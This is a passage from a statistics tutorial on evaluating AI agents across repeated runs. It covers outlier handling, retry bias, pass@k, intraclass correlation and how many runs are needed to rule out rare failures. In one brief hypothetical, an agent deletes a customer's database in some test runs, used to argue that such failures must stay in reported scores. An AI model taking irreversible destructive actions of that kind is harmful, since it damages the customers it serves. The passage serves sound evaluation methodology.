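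A simple check is to compare the mean, trimmed mean and median. In the steady-growth column, where no forecasts exploded, the three ratios agreed to within 0.05. If they differ widely, no single one describes the experiment, and the share of series that became much worse is often the clearest figure. The outliers here are whole series rather than repeated runs of one task, but the same check works for runs.

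### Tests based on ranks and trimmed means

Significance tests also depend on the estimand. The *Mann–Whitney test* compares every run of A with every run of B and counts how often A scores higher. With ten runs of each, A wins 90 of the 100 comparisons. A split this uneven would be rare if the designs had the same distribution of scores (p ≈ 0.0015). The t-test on the same data gave p = 0.63, and B had the higher mean. The two results are compatible because a run of A can usually beat a run of B even when ten runs of each don't settle which design has the higher expected score.

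Ranks don't depend on the size of a failure, so the p-value would still be 0.0015 if A's failed run had scored −1,000,000. A rank test also needs more than a few runs. With three runs each, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, even if every run of A beats every run of B. With five runs each, the smallest is 0.008. If one of A's five runs fails and the other four beat every run of B, the p-value is 0.15.

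Merrill and colleagues used the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which compares matched results, such as two models' errors on the same epidemic. It ranks the differences by size, then compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. A collapse counts for more in this test because the largest difference gets the highest rank. Nine gains and one very large loss in ten matched comparisons give a p-value of 0.08. With five comparisons, the p-value can't fall below 0.0625, so no result can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

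The forecasting paper adds that its results are significant whichever summary a reader prefers. However, the significance test uses the individual differences rather than any of the three summaries, so it confirms that forecasts tended to become worse but not that they became 360 times worse.

A researcher can also test a difference between trimmed means. Running an ordinary t-test on the runs that remain is a mistake, because it treats the data as if the extremes had never existed. Yuen's test, from 1974, corrects for this. If h runs remain out of n, and s_w is the standard deviation after winsorizing, the standard error of the trimmed mean is

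s_w √(n − 1) / √[h(h − 1)].

For design A, s_w is 1.34 and the standard error is 0.54. The ordinary formula applied to the eight remaining runs gives a standard error of 0.45, about 15% too small. If B's standard deviation is 1, Yuen's test gives a t of at least 7 in A's favour.

That confidence depends on only one run having failed. A second failure would stay in the trimmed sample, lower A's trimmed mean to about 87 and make its standard error very large. With five runs, 10% trimming would remove half a run from each end. Common software rounds this down to zero, so the "trimmed mean" is just the mean.

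### The bootstrap with five to ten runs

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty without assuming a bell curve. A computer draws a new sample of ten from the ten observed runs, allowing repeats, and calculates the summary. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The failed run appears once on average in each new sample of A, but 35% of the samples omit it and some include it three or more times. The interval for the mean is about 70 to 101. This is more sensible than the t-interval of roughly 67 to 113, which extends well past any score A has achieved. But its lower end is still too high, since a true mean of about 55 is consistent with the ten runs.

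The bootstrap can't produce a failure that isn't in the original sample, so its interval for A's first five runs is misleadingly narrow, as the t-test's was. A bootstrap interval for the median is narrow even when the data include the failure, because the median of ten resampled runs changes sharply only if the failed run is drawn at least five times.

Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for a single task need at least 20 to 30 runs. For a score across many tasks, 5 to 10 runs per task can be enough with the *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs within each task separately. The larger total number of runs helps because it is more likely to include rare failures. A failure with a 2% chance per run will be absent from five runs of one task 90% of the time, but from five runs of each of 26 tasks only about 7% of the time. The resulting interval is for the overall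 score on those 26 tasks. Five runs still give little information about any one task, and the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

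## When may a failed run be left out, and what should be reported beside the average?

A researcher may leave out a failed run if the test infrastructure caused the failure and was just as likely to spoil a good run as a bad one. Any other failure is part of how the design behaves and belongs in its average. Suppose design A averages 100 over nine runs and scores zero on a tenth, while design B averages 95. If an agent's faulty plan caused the zero, the run counts, and A's mean of 90 is lower than B's. A zero caused by a server crash can be left out, which raises A's mean to 100 and puts it ahead of B.

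### The case for exclusion

Infrastructure faults are too common to count as failures of the design. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench, leaves about 27% of runs out of its analysis of how agents' runs end, because of faults such as failed logins and crashed test environments. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, eight agents produced 1,182 runs, and 349 (30%) ended without a usable score. The most common cause was a failure of the API, the connection through which software calls a model. Scoring all these runs as zero would have made both benchmarks partly a measure of server quality.

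### Faults that depend on the agent

However, the cause of a failure is often unclear. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Under the strictest setting, the system stopped any run that exceeded the recommended amount, even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% when there was no limit.

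Tripling the allowance cut these errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't clearly change (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway, so excluding them would have inflated the score. For example, if the success rate were 60% with crashes counted as failures, leaving out the 5.8% of runs that crashed would raise it to 63.7%.

When the limit was raised from triple the recommended resources to no limit at all, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages and run out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The memory limit and the agent's choice of method together cause such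 a crash, so neither "infrastructure fault" nor "reasoning failure" fully describes it.

Scores varied by 6 points across the full range of resource limits, and Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

The number of calls also matters when comparing multi-agent designs. Suppose each model call has a 0.5% chance of timing out and ending the run. A design that makes 20 calls will lose 9.5% of its runs, and one that makes 100 calls will lose 39%. If the timeouts happen only on the test servers, they are only a testing problem. If customers will use the same servers, the second design is less dependable, and excluding its timeouts would hide that.

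An excluded run can also be a success. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can set up software for use, one run ended with an API error, but the files it left behind earned a perfect score when tested. The researchers still excluded the run from the count of valid runs.

### How retries inflate a score

Suppose a system succeeds in 50% of its runs, gives a wrong answer in 20% and goes round in circles until the time limit in 30%. A researcher who repeats every timed-out run until it finishes will report a success rate of 50/70, or 71%. If s is the true success rate and t the timeout rate, the reported rate is

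s / (1 − t).

Even a single retry would raise the result to 65%. *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of agents that search the files on a personal computer, allows retries after hard timeouts, empty answers and answers the software can't read, but not after wrong answers. An agent that returns nothing can therefore get a second chance that an agent with a wrong answer doesn't.

Retries can inflate a score even when the fault has nothing to do with the agent. Suppose half of all runs would succeed after 20 minutes and the other half would fail after 60, and the server has a 1% chance of crashing in any minute. About 82% of the successful runs will finish, but only 55% of the failing ones. If the researcher restarts every crashed run from the beginning, the reported success rate will be 60% instead of 50%. More generally, if p is the true success rate, and a and b are the chances that a successful and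 a failing run finish without a crash, the reported rate is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b].

This equals p only when a equals b. The assumption that failing runs last longer is realistic for coding agents, which often get stuck in loops.

The developers of the DeepSeek-V4 model noticed a similar problem with interrupted text generation. Grabowski's *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper* quotes their warning that "it is mathematically incorrect to regenerate unfinished requests from scratch". Short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting the unfinished ones favours short responses. *Handling Errors*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, also warns that retries can cause a "distribution shift". The software records the original errors, so a researcher can check how many runs needed a retry.

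Continuing an interrupted run from its last saved state avoids this bias. *Accelerate Bench* continues some interrupted runs and replaces others with new ones. For the eight agents with three runs per task, its published counts don't separate the two kinds, so readers can't tell how much bias remains in those agents' scores.

### Excluding runs because their scores are extreme

Some researchers remove any score more than two or three standard deviations from the mean. This rule works poorly with few runs, because an extreme score also increases the standard deviation. Among n runs, no score can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For ten runs the limit is 2.85, so a cutoff of three can never exclude a run. For five runs it is 1.79, so even a cutoff of two has no effect.

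Researchers must also choose whether to calculate the cutoff separately for each design. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, shows that separate cutoffs produce too many false positives. A significance test assumes that the designs perform equally, but separate cutoffs treat the same score as acceptable for one design and extreme for the other. André recommends excluding scores without regard to which design they came from.

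Karch (2023) replies that even a blind rule biases estimates and almost always makes confidence intervals invalid. The ten-run example supports Karch. Across all 20 runs of designs A and B, A's zero is 4.2 standard deviations below the mean. A blind cutoff of three standard deviations applies equally to both designs, but it removes a run only from A, the only design with a failure, and A then ranks first.

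Another reply to André, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, argues that the right rule depends on how the bad values arise, and that separate cutoffs are sometimes better. For agent runs, this is a reason to look in the logs for the cause of an extreme score, since the score alone is not enough to justify discarding the run.

### A defensible rule

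The researcher should list the faults that justify exclusion before seeing any results. A failed login or an outage at the model provider might qualify, but a run that exceeds its time, memory or budget limit should normally count as a failure. Whoever applies the list should see the error log but not the score or the name of the design. The researcher should publish the excluded runs with their causes, and report the results with and without those runs.

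Several recent benchmarks follow parts of this rule. *InfraBench* (2026), which has agents repair and configure computer systems, retries a run if a fault occurs before the agent starts work. After that, any damage the agent does counts against it, so it can't earn a retry by breaking its own network connection. *Async-RBench* (2026) repeats a run only after a documented infrastructure fault, uses the same settings, and never picks the best of several valid attempts. *Accelerate Bench* publishes the number of unscored runs by cause. When an agent had more than three eligible runs of a task, the three most recent counted, whatever their scores.

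Time limits need particular care because an agent can finish its work but keep running until it times out. *Benchmarks as Software* grades whatever a timed-out agent has left behind, and 11.8% of timed-out runs pass. Grading that work is fairer than scoring every timeout as zero, and it avoids inflating scores by retrying timed-out runs.

If the cause of some failures remains uncertain, the researcher can calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. With n planned runs, s successes and u unscored runs, the overall rate must lie between

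s/n and (s + u)/n.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, has only 11 unscored runs among the 2,073 in its additional experiments. These could change the overall success rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. The possible change is larger for OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, which covered only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure difficulties, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. A model that scored 70% on those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

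The strictest check of a comparison is to count every unscored run of the leading design as a failure and every unscored run of its rival as a success. If the leader still wins, the exclusions didn't decide the result. Faults that affect both systems equally distort a comparison less. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the same five Terminal-Bench tasks timed out during testing for both systems. The researchers counted them as failures, which lowered both scores but didn't change the difference between them.

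### Bankrupt shops and selected supermarkets

*E-Commerce Bench* keeps bankrupt runs in the average. Ten of its 90 runs, each a simulated year of running a shop, ended in bankruptcy, all under four of the 18 models. GPT-5.5 ranks third with an average of ¥702,000, behind Claude Fable 5 with ¥805,000. Leaving out GPT-5.5's two bankrupt runs would raise its average to about ¥1.17 million and put it second. Leaving out every model's bankrupt runs would move Claude Opus 4.6 from ninth to fifth, assuming those runs ended with almost nothing.

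These bankruptcies belong in the average because the agents controlled the money. A shop closes after its bank account has been overdrawn for ten mornings in a row. Across all the runs, accounts were overdrawn on 177 mornings, and on 66 of them the agent could have covered the shortfall just by transferring money from the shop's online wallet.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and reports only each model's best valid run. Seven models ran a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days, most of them with a choice of three scaffolds. The best run was the one that kept the store open longest, with final net worth and sales as tie-breakers.

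Selecting the best run hides how often the others fail. If a model keeps the store open for the full period in 30% of its runs, the best of three runs will do so 66% of the time. The method also favours models that get more attempts. GPT-5.5 was tested with only one scaffold because of its cost, so it may have had fewer chances of a lucky run, yet it had the highest net worth of the seven models.

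Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the strongest behaviour they observed. This strengthens their main conclusion, because four models failed within 73 days even in their best runs, and choosing typical runs would only have made the models look worse. The results are much weaker evidence for ranking the models by dependability.

### Measuring the bad runs

An average should appear beside at least one measure of the worst results. The simplest is the score of the worst run, but that score depends on how many runs there were. If a design fails in 10% of runs, the chance of at least one failure is 41% in five runs, and a failure is almost certain in 50. The worst of five runs of one design therefore isn't comparable with the worst of 50 runs of another.

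The *failure rate* avoids this problem if the researcher defines failure in advance and gives a confidence interval. For simulated businesses, a natural version is the *survival rate*, the share of runs that avoid bankruptcy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, report it beside the final cash balance in a simulation where agents negotiate a series of deals. Five models survived every session and finished with $380 to $443 on average. Grok 4.20 averaged $110 and went bankrupt in one of four sessions. With both figures, a reader can tell that the bankruptcy explains little of the gap, because even if that session ended at zero, the other three averaged only about $147.

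*Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst share α of runs. When low scores are bad, it is

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ Q(u) du, from u = 0 to u = α,

where Q(u) is the score below which a share u of the runs lies. For costs, the calculation uses the highest values instead. In the ten supply-chain runs, the worst 20% are the $11,000 run and one $1,000 run, so CVaR at 20% is $6,000. Unlike the failure rate, this measure reflects how bad the failures are.

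| Measure, ten runs each | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 95 |
| Median | 100 | 95 |
| Worst run | 0 | about 93 |
| Runs scoring below 50 | 1 in 10 | 0 in 10 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.3% to 45% | 0% to 31% |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 49 | about 94 |

The intervals overlap heavily, so ten runs aren't enough to show that B fails less often. CVaR is equally uncertain, because at 20% it averages only the two worst of the ten runs, and at 10% it is the single worst run.

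### Success in any attempt and in every attempt

For success-or-failure tasks, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averages over tasks. With m runs of each of N tasks and cᵢ successes on task i, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them as

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)],

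where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas consider every possible group of k runs and count the share with at least one success, or with nothing but successes.

Suppose an agent solves a task in eight of ten runs. Of the 252 possible groups of five runs, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average because it treats the observed rate as exact. Every group of five contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%.

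For DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, pass@5 was 52.9%, pass@1 was 34.4% and pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. If the agent always solved 34.4% of the tasks and never solved the rest, pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 34.4%. The real agent is between these extremes. It nearly always solves some tasks, almost never solves others and gets mixed results on many.

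If a model's first attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds, the chance that its next four attempts all succeed is pass^5 divided by pass@1. This is 45% for DeepSWE-preview and 77% for Devstral-2 in the simpler scaffold, where pass@1 was 63.5% and pass^5 was 49.1%.

A developer who can test several solutions and keep one that works should use pass@k, while a company whose agent must handle the same request correctly every time needs pass^k.

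### Matching the measure to the decision

Budgeting for many runs requires the mean, while the median describes a typical user's experience. For an action that can't be undone, the failure rate matters most, together with the harm a failure can do.

Rare harmful actions must stay in the results. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database in three of 100 test runs. A 10% trimmed mean drops the ten worst runs, so the agent can receive the same score as one that never deletes anything. A retry doesn't restore the database and can do further damage, such as paying a refund twice. In *From Evidence to Action*, the software never automatically retries an action with real consequences.

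A low rate can still matter when an agent runs often. If each run has a 0.1% chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one harmful action across 1,000 runs is 63%. A test of 100 runs would probably find none, and that result would still be compatible with a rate as high as 3.6%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. The score combines consistency between runs, robustness to small changes and faults, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. They tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs of each task.

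Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Recent models estimated their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer safety rules, but still often failed tasks they could solve.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. Part of the explanation may be the measure. For a task with an observed success rate p, they define the consistency of its outcomes as

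(2p − 1)².

The consistency measure equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A weak model can therefore score well by failing every time. The measure also overstates consistency when there are few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but with five runs its average score is 0.2.

The separate safety score is calculated by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from one. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of its runs and an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% therefore both score 0.99. Because even a separate safety score can hide rare severe violations, the number of severe violations should be reported beside it.

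## How many repeated runs are enough?

Two to five runs of each task are often enough to estimate an average success rate, provided there are many tasks. Describing how a system behaves on a single task takes more runs. Showing that a serious failure happens in fewer than 5% of runs takes 59 runs without one.

### The variance of a benchmark score

Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and a system attempts each one k times. Task i has its own success probability pᵢ, and the share of successes in k independent runs varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k. Let W be the within-task variance, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all tasks, and let B be the between-task variance, the variance of the probabilities themselves. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, the success rate observed on any one of them has variance B + W/k. The score is the average of n such rates, so

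variance of the score = B/n + W/(nk).

Suppose a system succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of 100 tasks and 0.3 on the other half. Its expected score is 60%. Each task's probability differs from that average by 0.3, so B = 0.3² = 0.09. W is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.15. With one run per task, the variance of the score is (0.09 + 0.15)/100 = 0.0024, so the standard error is 4.9 percentage points.

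| Runs per task | Standard error for new tasks of this kind | Standard error for these 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 pp | 3.9 pp |
| 3 | 3.7 pp | 2.2 pp |
| 5 | 3.5 pp | 1.7 pp |
| 10 | 3.2 pp | 1.2 pp |
| 30 | 3.1 pp | 0.7 pp |
| Unlimited | 3.0 pp | 0 |

The middle column never falls below 3.0 points because the score also depends on which 100 tasks are in the benchmark. The last column applies if the reader only wants to know how the system does on this fixed benchmark. The choice of tasks then adds no error, so B drops out and the standard error is √[W/(nk)], which more runs can make as small as needed.

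A common mistake is to treat all the runs as independent evidence. For five runs of each of the 100 tasks, this gives a standard error of √(0.24/500), or 2.2 points, which is too small for new tasks (the correct value is 3.5) and too large for the fixed benchmark (1.7). Milletarì and Kundu, who derive the same formula in their framework of November 2026, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error for new tasks was 7.3 points, but the pooled estimate was 2.5 and would have kept shrinking with every extra run. They also apply the formula one level up, to whole areas of work such as retail or banking, so a benchmark with five areas gives limited information about a sixth.

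Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the size of this mistake on real data. They ran 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, five times with each of two prompt versions, for a total of 15,840 runs. The pooled intervals were typically half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for these 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

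### More runs or more tasks?

For a fixed number of attempts, adding tasks always helps the score generalise more than repeating them, because a new task reduces both parts of the variance. With 500 attempts in the example, the standard error is 2.2 points for 500 tasks run once each, 3.5 for 100 tasks run five times, and 4.6 for 50 tasks run ten times.

But new tasks cost money too, since someone has to write them and check that the grading works. If a new task costs c times as much as a run, the most precise score for a given budget comes from

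k = √(c × W/B)

runs per task. In the example W/B is 1.67, so if a task costs as much as 20 runs, the best choice is about six runs of each. On the LeetCode problems W/B was only about 0.28, and five runs would be the best choice only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. The exact number isn't critical. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if problems cost ten times more than that, staying with five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best possible one. If they cost ten times less, it would be 9% wider.

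Repeats are a better use of extra runs than new tasks when the benchmark is fixed, when every available task is already in use, or when the researcher wants to know about individual tasks. They also help more than one would estimate from these figures when two designs attempt the same tasks, because much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Repeats can't correct for a set of tasks that differs from the work the system will do.

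### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = B/(B + W).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if each task always has the same outcome, and 0 if the system is equally likely to succeed on every task. In the example it is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. The ICC limits how much repeated runs can reduce the standard error of a score used to predict performance on new tasks. Unlimited runs would multiply the one-run standard error by √ICC, which in the example cuts it by 39%, from 4.9 points to 3.0.

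*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on a mathematics benchmark and found that going from one run to three reduced standard errors by only about 5%, which seems to suggest that repetition helps little. On a fixed benchmark, three independent runs would cut the standard error by 42%, since it falls with the square root of the number of runs. The reported standard errors must therefore include uncertainty from the choice of questions. By the formula, a 5% reduction corresponds to an ICC of about 0.85.

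| System and tasks | ICC | Cut from three runs | Largest possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions, ICC implied by the 5% | 0.85 | 5% | 8% |
| LeetCode problems, median model | 0.74 | 9% | 14% |
| GPT-5 with web search, questions that need several documents | 0.50 | 19% | 30% |
| The worked example | 0.375 | 24% | 39% |
| GPT-4o with web search, hardest GAIA questions | 0.30 | 27% | 45% |

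Repetition made little difference to the LeetCode scores because about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Those tests used a low temperature (0.3) and asked for a program in a single reply. Agents that search the web or use tools can vary much more. Where the intraclass correlation (ICC) is below 0.5, noise between runs is larger than the differences between tasks. *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), a post on the engineering blog of the job site Indeed, cites research that found this too.

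The two agent rows come from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, who ran each question 64 times. They conclude that the ICC settles by 8 to 16 runs on the easier two levels of GAIA, the set of general-assistant tasks, and by about 32 on the hardest level. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimated ICC fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight, 0.32 with 16 and 0.30 with 64.

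Most of that fall seems to come from the way they estimate B. They use the variance of the observed success rates, which also contains W/k of run-to-run noise and is therefore too high when k is small. If the true ICC is 0.30, their method should give about 0.48 with two runs, 0.35 with eight and 0.33 with 16, which is close to what they found. The remedy is to subtract the noise:

estimate of W = average over tasks of p̂(1 − p̂) × k/(k − 1)

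estimate of B = variance of p̂ across tasks − (estimate of W)/k,

where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. Zhou and colleagues, who use this correction, estimated the ICC from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared it with the value on the other half. The typical error was 0.09 to 0.11, and using all five runs only reduced it to 0.08. The remaining error came from the small number of problems. A pilot of two or three runs per task is thus usually enough to decide whether more are worthwhile, although the hardest level of GAIA has just 26 questions, and no number of runs makes up for that.

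W is a better measure than ICC for comparing the consistency of two systems, because a system can have a higher ICC and still vary more from run to run. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's ICC was 0.63, about twice GPT-4o's, and Mustahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 behaves more predictably. But their figures imply that W was about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5's results varied more between runs. GPT-4o was consistent mainly because it nearly always failed, succeeding only 6.6% of the time. GPT-5's ICC was higher because the differences between questions grew even more than the variation between runs.

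### Thirty runs of each system

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated every test 30 times. It compared ten reasoning strategies, all using GPT-4.1 Nano, and separately compared 12 models. A strategy is a way of using a model, such as asking once, taking a vote among several answers or searching through a tree of partial solutions. Each system worked on six sets of 50 to 109 problems, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnets.

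Their best-known figure comes from HotpotQA, one of the six sets, whose questions require facts from several documents. The top strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so a single run of each would rank them wrongly almost a quarter of the time. The two strategies were ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and looking things up, and Fleet of Agents, which develops several lines of reasoning in parallel and concentrates on the promising ones. If the scores roughly follow bell curves with equal spread, averaging three runs of each would reduce the chance of a wrong ranking to about 10%, and averaging five would reduce it to about 5%.

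After 30 runs, the averages are much clearer. Over all six sets, Fleet of Agents came first with 0.455 and a tree search came second with 0.415. The paper's text calls this lead uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, but the published intervals, 0.45 to 0.46 and 0.40 to 0.42, don't overlap. These intervals come from repeated runs on the same problems, so they don't establish that the lead would hold on other problems.

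The median width of the 95% intervals for strategies fell from about 5 points with three runs to 2.3 with ten and 1.7 with 30. For models, it fell from about 5 to 3.2 and then 1.9. Most of the narrowing came between three and ten runs.

As in the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. Potamitis and colleagues tested three strategies on three sets of problems at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, and scores often varied as much at 0 as at 0.7. This may be partly because some of the strategies make random choices of their own.

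One change did reduce the spread between runs. Search strategies use a model to judge which partial solutions look promising, and the researchers replaced that judgement with an exact check on the arithmetic puzzles. This also raised the average score. In the variance formula, halving W has the same effect as doubling the number of runs, so a better checker can reduce the number of runs needed as well as improve the system.

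### Why the repeat effect is only 1%

Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variance in scores on individual problems among its sources. Most of it came from differences between problem sets, systems and problems, and from their interactions. The "repeat" effect accounted for 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models, while 24.8% and 26.7% remained unexplained. At first sight, reruns seem to contribute very little to the variance compared with some unknown source.

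The repeat effect measures only whether a whole run was better or worse than the others, as could happen if the server malfunctioned. Ordinary one-off failures affect different problems in different runs, so they nearly cancel out in a run's total. If independent noise makes up 25% of the variance for single problems, its share in the average of 100 problems is only 0.25%.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* has an example of differences on individual tasks cancelling out in the overall success rate. An agent using GPT-5.4-mini attempted 187 online-shopping tasks three times. Its overall success rate was 38.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points between runs. Yet it solved 46.5% of the tasks at least once and 27.8% every time, so it solved about 35 tasks in some runs but not others.

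The unexplained quarter of the variance in *ReasonBENCH* must contain this noise, and probably consists mostly of it. The calculation had already accounted for the problem, the system and how well that system does on that problem, so two results from the same system on the same problem can differ only because they come from different runs. *ReasonBENCH* leaves variation within problems to future work and calls the residual unexplained, which is true in that none of the measured factors predicts it. Some of the residual may come from grading, since a language model marks one of the six sets. Some of the noise may also fall outside the residual, because the number of tokens used varies between runs and explains 5.7% of the variance for strategies.

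### When runs vary more than chance allows

The variance formula assumes that the runs of a task are independent. *Overdispersion* means that success counts vary more than they would if the runs were independent. If a system succeeds in 60% of its runs, the number of successes in five independent runs has a variance of 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the variance across many groups of five runs is clearly larger than 1.2, the success probability must differ between the groups.

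The *beta-binomial model* allows for this by giving each group its own success probability, drawn from a distribution between 0 and 1. For m runs with an average success probability p, the variance of the number of successes is then

mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)/(κ + 1)].

The concentration κ measures how tightly the probabilities cluster around p. If κ is very large, the last factor is close to 1 and the runs behave as if they were independent. With five runs and κ = 4, the factor is 1.8 and the variance rises from 1.2 to 2.16.

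Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, add this to a *Rasch model*, which comes from research on school tests. In a Rasch model, a system of ability a succeeds on a task of difficulty d with probability

1/(1 + e^(d − a)).

The Rasch model assumes that the same tasks are hard for every system. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a set of tool-use tasks, letting the success probabilities vary around the Rasch prediction markedly improved the fit. The ranking of the systems hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

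The right response to overdispersion depends on its cause. If a system is better at some tasks than its general ability predicts, the extra variation belongs to B, and more tasks will reduce its effect. If runs made on the same day share a condition, such as a slow server or an updated model, more runs on that day help less than expected, and spreading them over several days would help. Ten runs with a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as five independent ones, by the formula given earlier for correlated judges. Zhou and colleagues submitted all five runs of each problem in the same batch, so their data can't show this kind of drift.

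### When many runs are worth the cost

Many runs are easiest to justify when the average isn't the main interest. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each of its data-science prompts about 100 times to find out how often a model completes the task, gets the right answer and writes code that runs. *Beyond the Singular* argues more generally that several answers per question improve the estimate of a benchmark score. This is compatible with the 5% result, because the improvement can be small.

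Measuring reliability takes more runs than measuring a success rate. Suppose a system solves a task 90% of the time, so its chance of succeeding five times in a row, pass^5, is 59%. After ten runs, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points for the success rate but 33 points for pass^5, by a formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive. After 20 runs, the standard error for pass^5 is still 23 points. Averaging over 100 similar tasks would divide these errors by ten, so a benchmark's overall pass^5 can be fairly precise even when the estimates for individual tasks are not.

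Estimating average costs or profits can take far more runs than estimating success rates. If the true collapse rate in the supply-chain example is one run in ten, the true mean cost is $2,000 and the true standard deviation is $3,000. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the mean, or $200, a researcher needs (3,000/200)² = 225 runs. If the score recorded only whether the run collapsed, 12 runs would reduce the standard error to a tenth of the 90% success rate. A three-run pilot would not help plan the cost experiment, because 73% of such pilots would contain no collapse.

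### Ruling out a rare failure

If a failure has probability q in each run, the chance that n independent runs all avoid it is (1 − q)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of q or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q).

For a 5% failure rate this gives 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8% and 0.95⁵⁸ is just above 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without a failure | Chance that 30 runs miss it |
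|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4% |
| 5% | 59 | 21% |
| 1% | 299 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 97% |

As a quick approximation, n runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above 3/n at 95% confidence. This is a one-sided limit, which suits someone who only wants to know how high the failure rate could be. Keeping the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval below 5% takes 72 runs without a failure.

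Ruling out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 93 runs if one failure is allowed and 124 if two are. The researcher has to choose the number of runs and of permitted failures in advance. Someone who plans 59 runs, sees a failure and then continues to 93 has given the system a second chance to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

How runs are spread across tasks matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose a system always fails on 5% of tasks and never on the others. A researcher who picks one task at random and runs it 59 times has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. Running 59 random tasks once each gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If a one-off failure is equally likely on every task, both experiments are equally likely to detect it. A researcher who doesn't yet know which kind of failure to expect should therefore spread the runs over many tasks.

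### Intervals for small samples

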